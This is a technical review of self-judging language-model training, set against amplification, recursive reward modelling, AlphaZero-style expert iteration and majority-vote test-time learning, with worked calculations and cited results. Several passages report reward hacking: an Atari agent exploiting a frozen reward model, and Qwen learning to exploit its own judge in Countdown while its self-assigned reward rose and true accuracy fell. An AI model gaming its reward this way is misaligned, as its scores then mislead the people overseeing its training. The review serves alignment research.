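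The program helps show that the coordinator's role is to base coordination on something other than $X$'s own judgments. The program used no human judgment, but it split each question correctly, and training $X$ couldn't change it. $H'$ serves the same purpose because, although it is a model, it learns from $H$'s decisions.

Hubinger goes further and notes that $H$ can simply be the model itself for some fixed fraction of the time, and that the resulting procedure is effectively the same. A small calculation suggests why this works and where it stops working. Let $x_t$ be the model's accuracy on some question after $t$ rounds, and let $h$ be the accuracy of a person with the model's help, which for simplicity stays constant. The person handles a fraction $p$ of the training examples. On the rest the model stands in, and in the worst case it only repeats what it would have said anyway. Then

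$$x_{t+1} = p\,h + (1-p)\,x_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = h - (1-p)^t\,(h - x_0).$$

If the person handles a tenth of the examples, the gap between $x_t$ and $h$ shrinks by 90% in about 22 rounds. If the person handles a hundredth, this takes about 229 rounds. Accuracy converges to $h$ for any $p$ above zero, but stays at $x_0$ if $p$ is zero.

Handing over more of the coordinator's work therefore slows the correction, and handing over all of it stops the correction. Similarly, a triangle's area shrinks gradually as one corner slides towards the opposite side, but it remains a triangle until the corner reaches that side.

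The calculation assumes that the person sees a fair sample of questions. Hubinger also mentions letting the model stand in for the person more often when it is confident. If the person never sees the questions on which the model is most confident, $p$ is zero for those questions, and a confident mistake persists even though the person still sees other questions.

### Judges that split the task silently

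A judge that reasons at length before giving its verdict may be splitting the task without anyone asking it to. In the permutation example, it could write that $\sigma^2(1) = 2$ and $\sigma^2(2) = 4$, conclude that the answer is 4, and reject the other three answers. It would then be using its knowledge of squares much as $H$ does.

The claim that self-judging leaves the task whole faces a serious objection, because current models often reason before they answer. Christiano (2019), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, counts something similar as amplification. He describes a policy that updates a workspace of notes and runs many times to "think longer" about an issue. The next model then learns to reach the same conclusion directly.

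But if long reasoning improves the judge, the policy could reason for just as long before answering. It would then find $\sigma^4(1)$ for itself, and the judge would have little to add. The judge keeps an advantage only if it gets more time or an easier problem than the policy. Simonds and colleagues suggest another way to give the judge an advantage, which is to let it run code while the policy works without it.

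A judge that reasons also splits the task itself. If it omits the extra step for odd exponents, it will reason carefully to the wrong answer and reject the right one. Silent splitting therefore moves self-judging from the lower-left cell of the table to the lower-right one, but still without an outside coordinator.

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggests that a policy that thinks longer may become both smarter and more aligned, as long as it starts close enough to aligned. Self-judging would need a similar starting point, since it has no coordinator to supply good standards later.

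### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Some of the most successful loops of this form have no human coordinator. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Its network looks at a position and predicts which move the program will eventually choose and who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using the network's predictions to decide which continuations to explore. The network then learns to predict the move the search chose, so the next search starts from better predictions.

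AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and researchers call the general approach expert iteration. In its common form, $O(X)$ is a tree search guided by $X$. The search amplifies $X$ because looking ahead finds better moves than the network's first guess. The rules of the game supply the objective by determining who has won. Christiano and colleagues say their method is very similar to expert iteration, and that the key difference is that theirs has no external objective. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and amplification as building one up.

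This weakens the claim that the coordinator is what makes amplification useful. AlphaZero works without a coordinator because the rules of the game can correct it. In amplification, $H$ has to provide the corrections as well as split the questions.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner points out that the rules of Go contribute a lot. Someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so every game gives some evidence about which positions are good. Christiano agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and adds that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

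If AlphaGo Zero had no rules for winning, its network could give both players a 50% chance in every position and learn nothing from its own search. A search that relied only on the network's estimates would rate every move equally good and return 50% again, exactly matching the network's estimate. A single finished game, scored by the rules, would break this match because one player would have won and the other lost.

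Self-judging resembles this version of AlphaGo Zero more than it resembles amplification. It reinforces an existing signal, as expert iteration does, instead of building one from smaller questions. But the signal is the model's own opinion, not the result of a game. This may still be useful, because a network that had already learned to recognise good positions could use search to improve its play for a while without new results. However, game results would no longer show when it had misjudged a position.

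### Self-judging as a descendant of reward modelling

The argument so far treats amplification as the starting point. Self-judging can also be read as a development of reward modelling, the approach used in RLHF. It still compares finished answers and learns from preference pairs, but it merges the reward model with the policy.

Both approaches also start from the same concern about frozen reward models. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues recommend that people keep giving feedback during training to correct these mistakes as the agent finds them. Yuan and colleagues also stopped freezing the judge, but they updated it through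 its own training rather than new human feedback.

On this reading, self-judging is most closely related to recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed for work that people can't evaluate unaided. A person first trains an agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modelling. $A_1$ then helps the person evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which then helps them evaluate $A_3$. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey that numbers the agents from $A_0$, stresses that the first agent learns from human feedback alone.

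"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so the person judges the novel with help from assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant's job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so a person can train the assistants by the same method.

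Leike and colleagues allow all the agents to be copies of the same agent, and they expect the person to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the agents improve. This brings their proposal close to self-judging, but a person still gives the feedback. Each assistant also has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to evaluate, whereas a self-judge grades the whole output.

The recursion can make progress because each step involves a narrower task. Similarly, the definition $n! = n \times (n-1)!$, together with $0! = 1$, can be used to calculate a factorial because each step refers to a smaller number until it reaches zero. The equation $n! = n!$ is also true, but it can't be used to calculate anything. A model that evaluates its answer by asking itself whether the whole answer is good comes close to the second equation. It avoids this circularity only if judging the answer is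 easier than writing it.

Leike and colleagues warn that when an evaluation is split up, the parts have to cover everything that matters, because the new agent may change any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no assistant checks whether the novel's ending follows from its beginning, training won't reward an ending that does. They suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could point out what is missing. The self-rewarding experiment had no agent looking for omissions, and its grading prompt lacked a separate criterion for truth.

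Leike and colleagues also leave open whether mistakes would build up in recursive reward modelling, with a small error by $A_1$ leading to a larger one in $A_2$, or whether agents that look for each other's errors could keep them small. The same question applies to self-judging, but without a person giving feedback at every level.

Leike and colleagues connect the two lines of work by describing recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Hubinger draws the same equivalence, with a person assisted by the previous model overseeing each new one. Self-judging is therefore a poor match for the amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, in which $X$ learned to copy answers that $H$ had assembled. It much more closely matches amplification by reward with the person removed and the judge's task made as large as the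 policy's.

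## Can a model that grades itself exceed its own judgment?

Without a person, a self-judging model has only its own judgment to learn from. People who claim that such a model can improve itself may mean that its answers get better, that its answers become better than its judge can recognise, or that its judge improves.

A model that trains on its own grades is like a pianist who records ten takes of a piece and practises until she can reliably play as well as in the best one. She will improve, but she can't choose a take for avoiding a wrong note that she doesn't hear. To get past that point, she needs a better ear. The rising win rates in the self-rewarding experiments support only the claim that the model's answers improved. Its scores as a judge rose little after it was trained on the first grading examples.

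### Measuring what a judge can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that shows how much a judge could teach a policy before any training takes place. They call it the generation-verification gap:

$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

$f$ is the model that writes the answers, and $g$ is the model that checks them. $J(f)$ is the average true quality of $f$'s answers, such as the share that match an answer key. $\hat u_g$ is the score $g$ gives an answer, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is $f$ with the probability of each answer multiplied by the answer's weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

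Suppose $f$ writes ten answers, four of them right, and $g$ accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. If accepted answers get weight 1 and rejected answers get weight 0, five answers remain, and three of them are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Because $J$ uses the answer key, not the judge's scores, a model can't produce a gap just by approving of its own choices. The gap is positive if, for every prompt, better answers tend to get more weight. If the model always gives the same answer, the gap is zero however good the judge is, because there is nothing to choose between.

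Training then has to reproduce the reweighted answers. If training loses at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, one round improves the policy by at least $\operatorname{gap}(f,f) - \varepsilon$. This is the same condition as in amplification, where a round helps only if the composite gains more than distillation loses.

A policy that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. On a single prompt, improving from 50% to 75% or from 90% to 95% gives a relative gap of 50%.

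### Better answers without new information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. For example, sharpening a photograph of a number plate doesn't add information about the plate. Self-training processes a model's own output, so it may seem that the model can't gain anything from it.

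Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model that grades itself gains easier access to information it already has. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but most people would need time to find 83 and 97. Writing the factors down adds no information in the technical sense, but it saves the next reader the work of finding them.

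Something similar can happen within a language model. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it splits evenly between two explanations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%. After "No" it always gives the same explanation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with "Yes" and miss the most likely complete answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely one can be extremely hard when answers are long.

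Huang and colleagues call it sharpening when training shifts a model towards answers that it already scores highly. With $r_{\text{self}}$ as the model's score for its own answers, a fully sharpened model returns

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before sharpening. If training raises the "No" answer above 50%, picking the likeliest word at each step is guaranteed to find it.

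Sharpening improves answers only if the model tends to give better answers higher scores. Huang and colleagues tested this by having seven models write 50 answers to each question on six tasks and keep the answer they gave the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely word at each step. Their main theorems also use probability as the score, so they apply to self-judging only by analogy. The framework does, however, allow scores from a model prompted to judge.

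The starting model must also give good answers some probability, or it will never sample them and the judge will have nothing to find. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's highest-scoring answer to $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If that answer always has a probability of 1%, the coefficient is 100. Four samples, the number used in the original self-rewarding experiment, would then include it only about 4% of the time. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. With a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

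In the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and checking their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Huang and colleagues show that training which deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer, if the set of possible models has a helpful structure. Even with exploration, the model's own scores still determine which answers count as good.

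### A limit on repeated self-training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, extend the information argument to many rounds. Let $X$ be the ability that training aims for, $P_t$ the model's weights after $t$ rounds and $Q_t$ the data the model generates with those weights. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If nothing but $P_t$ supplies information about $X$, then

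$$I(Q_t;X) \le I(P_t;X) \quad\text{and}\quad I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X).$$

Neither the generated data nor the next model can contain more information about the target $X$ than the current model does. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment. It holds for any way of generating data and any training method, as long as random choices such as sampling are independent of $X$.

The assumption is strict, and the original self-rewarding experiment doesn't meet it, because Claude 2's checks and the grading prompt both brought in information from outside the model.

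Even where the assumption holds, the inequality limits information, not accuracy. The definition of $\sigma$ determines $\sigma^4(1)$, so the answer adds no information, but a real model may still get it wrong 98% of the time. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a model becoming excellent at mathematics by practising alone. It matters more for facts that can't be worked out, such as the name of a village's first mayor, which no number of rounds will recover if it is in neither the weights nor the prompt.

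Wang and colleagues also report an experiment in which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, trained on mathematics problems for 15 rounds. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The chance that at least one of eight answers was right fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

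These results can't test the theorem, because this loop checked answers against an answer key, which the theorem's assumption excludes. The theorem also doesn't predict the decline, because it allows a model to lose information, keep it, or use it better. The experiment shows that repeated training on a model's own output can narrow its range of answers even when the checker is reliable.

### A worked example of the ceiling

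A small calculation shows how a policy can improve a lot and still get stuck. Suppose a policy starts with 40% of its answers correct on every prompt. On 70% of prompts, the judge accepts right answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.4. On the other 30%, these probabilities are swapped. After each round, the policy exactly reproduces the mix of answers the judge accepted, and the judge doesn't change.

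If a share $p$ of answers is right on a prompt that the judge ranks correctly, the share after one round is

$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.4\,(1-p)}.$$

With a starting accuracy of 40%, this gives $0.32/0.56$, or 57.1%. On the other prompts, the two acceptance rates swap and accuracy falls to 25%. The average is $0.7 \times 57.1\% + 0.3 \times 25\% = 47.5\%$.

| Round | Prompts ranked correctly | Prompts ranked backwards | All prompts |
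|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 14.3% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 7.7% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 4.0% | 65.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy approaches 70%, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers right answers. The gap is then zero, although 30% of answers are wrong.

In one sense, the policy exceeds its judge. Its accuracy approaches 70%, while only 56% of the judge's individual verdicts are correct at the start. Repeated selection turns a slight but consistent preference for right answers into near certainty. But it does the same with a slight preference for wrong answers, so the policy never learns to answer the prompts where the judge prefers the wrong answer.

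The loop also gives no warning that right answers are becoming rare on prompts where the judge is wrong. The judge accepts 58% of answers at the start and 80% in the limit, where the rate is the same whether the judge is right or wrong about a prompt. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one right answer falls from 98% to 78% in four rounds, even as average accuracy rises by 25 points.

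In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they take the share of right answers the checker accepts and subtract the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, the difference is 0.4 on most prompts and −0.4 on the rest. Wrong answers eventually die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative, while at zero nothing changes systematically. The size of the difference affects only the speed. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to a code checker, a 3-billion-parameter model switched from improving to getting worse when the difference was near zero, as they had predicted. They also found that training can't create a kind of answer whose initial probability is zero.

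The ceiling can also be lower than the policy's starting point. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a statistical model that repeatedly generates data, discards whatever an outside checker rejects, and retrains on the rest. Early rounds can help by removing random error, but over many rounds the model's estimate converges to the checker's. If a person is 170 cm tall and the checker's estimate is 172, a model that starts at 180 improves as it moves toward 172, but one that starts at 171 gets worse. A stricter checker changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint. The proofs cover linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model, and assume a fixed checker, so they don't show what happens when the judge changes along with the policy.

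### How large the gap is in practice

Song and colleagues were the first to measure the gap systematically in language models. They tested several families of open models that had not yet had any instruction training, sampling 128 answers to each prompt and having a model check each answer once.

On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. The smallest models had almost no gap, although they could solve some of the problems. The researchers then ran the whole loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged without reasoning first, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

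The results also depended heavily on the task, as these figures for Qwen-2 models show.

| Model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

On trivia, a model that doesn't know an answer usually can't recognise it either. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from self-judging, even with four-by-four grids. For the 72-billion-parameter model, selection would almost triple accuracy, from 8.8% to about 26%. Sudoku should suit self-judging much better than trivia, since checking a completed grid takes only a few comparisons, but an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out.

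As in the worked example, the range of answers shrank. With each round, the models became more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

A gap near zero doesn't prove that a model has used all its knowledge. Song and colleagues tried three ways of prompting Qwen-2 72B to judge answers. Used separately, they gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three checks gave a gap of 3.7 points. A model's judgment depends partly on how researchers ask for it, so a better grading prompt can raise the ceiling without changing the model's weights.

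### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

People often recognise a name that they can't recall, which may seem to conflict with the trivia results. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that language models can do this too. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models only on plain statements of each fact, so the models had never practised the test questions.

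The models learned to verify facts before they could produce them, so for a while verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training and reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce the old facts sooner than the ability to verify them. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years.

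These results are compatible with the near-zero gaps on trivia because the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer to accept or reject, while Song and colleagues had the model choose among its own answers. If a model would recognise the name of the cure but almost never writes it, self-training can't use that knowledge. A person could use it by supplying the name as a candidate answer.

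Updating a fact caused a different problem. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both the old and the new one. Such a judge can't help choose between them. If 60% of the policy's answers are up to date and the judge accepts old and new equally often, 60% of the accepted answers will be up to date too.

### Whether better answers make a better judge

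The ceiling in the worked example would rise if the judge improved along with the policy, as Yuan and colleagues hoped.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether practice at answering improves judging, and vice versa. They trained some copies of three Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems, and others only to decide whether their own solutions were correct. Both kinds of training used an answer key and ran for 1,000 steps. They then tested how well each copy judged another model's solutions.

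| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging, made the middle one a worse judge, and helped the largest nearly as much as training to judge did. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification. Their measurements of the smallest model judging its own solutions support this. The result for the largest model suggests that the effect of solving on judging may depend on size, but three models are too few to tell.

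Practice at judging carried over more reliably to solving. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the copies trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve them. The largest copy trained to judge also used about a quarter as much text per problem as its counterpart trained to solve.

This is a difficulty for self-judging, which usually trains the policy and relies on the judge to improve along with it. Training the judge directly seems to work better, but Chen and colleagues could do that because they had an answer key for labeling verdicts as correct or incorrect. In a closed loop, the judge would have to supply those labels itself.

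### Can a student outgrow its teacher's mistakes?

The main objection to a ceiling on self-judging training is that students sometimes do better than the labels they learn from. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when a weaker model supplies the labels for a stronger one. The 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reported that strong models often outperformed their weak supervisors. If a model can surpass a weaker teacher, perhaps it can also surpass its own earlier judgment.

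Whether a model can exceed its own judgment depends partly on the kind of mistakes it makes when grading. Suppose a teacher labels whole numbers as even or odd and gets 20% of them wrong at random. Most labels are still right for every final digit, so a student who looks for a simple rule will find the correct one and make no mistakes. Now suppose the teacher mislabels only numbers ending in 0 or 8, always calling them odd. The error rate is still 20%, but the mistakes follow a pattern, and a student who fits the labels will learn it.

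The same contrast appears if the judge in the worked example has its average error rates on every prompt, accepting right answers with probability 0.68 and wrong ones with probability 0.52.

| Round | Mistakes concentrated on 30% of prompts | Same mistakes spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 66.1% |
| 10 | 69.9% | 90.7% |
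| Limit | 70% | 100% |

The two judges give almost the same results for four rounds, so a short experiment couldn't distinguish them. The published self-judging experiments ran for two to four rounds.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random grading errors affect training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and reversed every test result for a share of the prompts. They drew these prompts again each time, so no problem was always graded backwards. With up to 20% of results reversed, the final score was within one point of the score with correct grading, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The uncertainty was larger than these differences. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. When a share $p$ is reversed, the average push in the right direction is $1-2p$ times its normal strength, so at 30% it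 is still 0.4 times as strong.

Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments don't cover a checker with persistent blind spots. They also replaced the program that runs the tests with models that predicted the results. The best score on held-out problems was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests and 0.487 before training. Even the weaker judge therefore helped, but it produced only about half the gain that real tests did. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the comparison doesn't show which of its errors limited the gain.

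Even ordinary automatic tests can have errors concentrated in particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on weak tests that let some wrong programs pass. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for tests that are right on average, wrong programs didn't become more common, but in two of three sets of runs their share stayed flat instead of shrinking. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance.

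Asking a judge for more grades removes only random error. Suppose the judge in the worked example votes 11 times independently on each answer. On the prompts it ranks backwards, the majority vote now accepts 99% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. On the other prompts, those figures are reversed. One round then achieves as much as two did before, but the limit is still 70%.

The worked example leaves out one way past the ceiling because it treats every prompt separately. A policy that learns a sound method on prompts its judge ranks correctly might also use it to answer the others correctly. The judge would still rank wrong answers higher on those prompts, so further training would tend to undo the gain unless the judge improved too. Song and colleagues looked for improvements beyond what selection alone could explain. They found some in the first round for two models, but traced them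 to answers in the required format rather than better reasoning.

A strong student can also use its own knowledge to correct for a weak teacher's mistakes, but a model that teaches itself has little or no such advantage. Even a separate judge can be too weak to help. When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable, and a smaller model checking a larger one did not always produce a positive gap.

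## What can drive improvement when nothing outside corrects the loop

A self-judging policy can improve only while its judge can tell its better answers from its worse ones, and in Song and colleagues' experiments that ability had almost disappeared after two or three rounds. To keep improving without outside correction, a loop has to get better answers or better judgments out of the same weights. Researchers have tried choosing tasks that are easier to check than to do, looking for agreement among many samples, having the model criticise and revise its own work, and ordering practice from easy to hard.

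### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In Countdown, the number puzzle Simonds and colleagues used, finding an answer can take a long search, but checking one takes two or three steps of arithmetic. Four numbers allow 7,680 expressions that use each number once (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets). A model that does simple arithmetic reliably can therefore recognise solutions it seldom finds.

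Even so, only one of the four grading prompts stopped Qwen 2.5 7B from learning to exploit its judge. Under the other three, the judge also rejected almost all wrong answers at first, but its reward later diverged from the true reward. The researchers also ran a rule-based checker, without which these three failed runs would have looked successful.

An imperfect judge can still drive improvement. On a set of simpler integrals, the same model accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones, and its accuracy still rose. But the share of wrong solutions it accepted gradually increased during training.

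*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports preliminary evidence that training on a model's own checks keeps working where training on its confidence or majority votes collapses. The paper classifies these checks as an external reward because they rely on a property of the task. But this property helps only if the model can carry out the check, as the Sudoku results showed, and changing the model's weights can still change the verdict.

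### Agreement among samples

Some tasks are hard to check, but right answers to them may still match each other while wrong answers differ. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this pattern to train a model on an unlabeled test. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the samples and rewards those that match the label. Every label comes from the model being trained, but this isn't self-judging because no model assesses the answers.

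Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time. The majority of 64 samples is then right about 95% of the time. If the model gets it right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a general bound for two-answer questions. If the model is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ samples vote against the answer it prefers overall is at most

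$$e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}.$$

This bound is the same for 40% as for 60%, so taking more samples makes a wrong majority as consistent as a right one. The method works better on questions with many possible answers, because a right answer with 30% of the votes can win if the wrong answers split the rest.

*CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs. Much of this gain comes from training the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by majority vote. If the trained model always gave the starting model's most common answer, its accuracy would exactly match that of the starting model's majority vote. The method's developers claimed that their trained models were more accurate than that vote.

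*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied which answer each question settles on and found that a model can end up more or less accurate than its first vote. When two answers start almost level, chance differences in the first few groups of samples decide which one wins. In one simulated question, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. Such a reversal gains the model a question if the second answer is right, and loses it one if the first answer was right. Chance wouldn't produce a consistent gain, so beating the first vote across a whole test requires practice on some questions to help with others. The outcome also seems to be final. In the multiple-choice sets where training continued, one answer had reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other answer ever overtook it.

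*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions on which the majority vote is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. When the majority is wrong, each update makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that accuracy rose and then fell with every vote-based or confidence-based reward it tested. How soon accuracy fell depended more on the starting model than on any engineering choice.

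*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes training in which the reward a model assigns itself keeps rising while its accuracy falls. In the extreme case, the model ends up giving the same answer, such as 7, to every problem. Training on one problem can worsen the model's answers to others because it changes the weights used for all of them. The paper finds that collapse gets worse as the training set grows, which fits the finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that small datasets avoid collapse.

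Safeguards have helped only a little. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes ways to keep training from eliminating correct minority answers. One of them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 42.3% to 44.6%. *CoRE* replaces the plain vote with a more elaborate consensus method and gains 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the plain vote. Neither approach adds new evidence about which answer is right.

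### Critique and revision

Voting can only choose among answers the model has already written, but a model that criticises a draft and then rewrites it may produce an answer it would seldom have written from scratch. Critique and revision is the closed-loop method closest to amplification, because the calls to the model do different jobs and their combined output can be better than that of any single call.

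Prompting a model to criticise itself often isn't enough, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found much the same with Qwen3-8B on science questions it almost never got right. It solved 1.5% of them without a critic and 2.1% when it could revise its answers using its own criticism. In their mathematics experiments, the critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy hardly moved.

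### Practice from easy to hard

A judge makes fewer mistakes on easy problems, so a model can start with those and move on to harder ones as it improves. In the permutation task from the 2018 amplification experiments, the model similarly learned squares before fourth powers, but $H$ built each harder answer out of easier ones. Changing only the order of practice doesn't guarantee that what a model learns on easy problems will carry over to harder ones.

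### Closed loops on Knights and Knaves puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how far a closed loop can go. It compares models given only a set of unlabeled puzzles with models trained on true labels.

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Anna were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then his statement would be true, making Anna a knight, which is a contradiction. So Anna is a knight and Ben is a knave. Checking this answer only requires comparing each statement with it. Finding the answer can be much harder, because the number of possible combinations grows from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

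For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts accepted it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it. DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Most runs used puzzles with two or three people for training and two to eight for testing. In critique and revision, the judge explained what was wrong with a solution and the policy rewrote it, for up to four rounds. If the judge rejected one version and accepted the next, they formed a pair.

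The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model from Google with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round on 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round with critique and revision | 42.2% | – |
| One round on 2–5 people, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Three rounds on 2–3 people | 44.1% | – |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

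Every closed loop in the table improved the model, but none matched the corresponding result with true labels. Qi and colleagues put the remaining gap at 8 to 13 points, but they compare closed loops of every kind with the 53.3% reached after two stages of training on true labels. It is fairer to compare equal numbers of rounds or stages. One round of self-judging gained 9.7 points, compared with 15.6 for one round of true labels, and two stages of self-judging gained 13.8 points, compared with 22.3 for two stages of true labels. In both cases, self-judging produced about 62% of the gain from true labels.

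The closed-loop figures are slightly high because Qi and colleagues tried several acceptance thresholds, and the table gives the best result for each kind of training. In the last row, for example, the four thresholds gave results from 40.1% to 44.8%. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

Most of the apparent benefit of ordering the puzzles from easy to hard may come from an extra round of training. The ordered run reached 44.8% after two rounds, while the mixed run reached 41.1% after one. Two rounds on the easy puzzles alone reached 43.3%, and the difference between that and 44.8% is within the variation between repeated tests. Ordering helped about as much with true labels, so it doesn't specifically make up for a weak judge.

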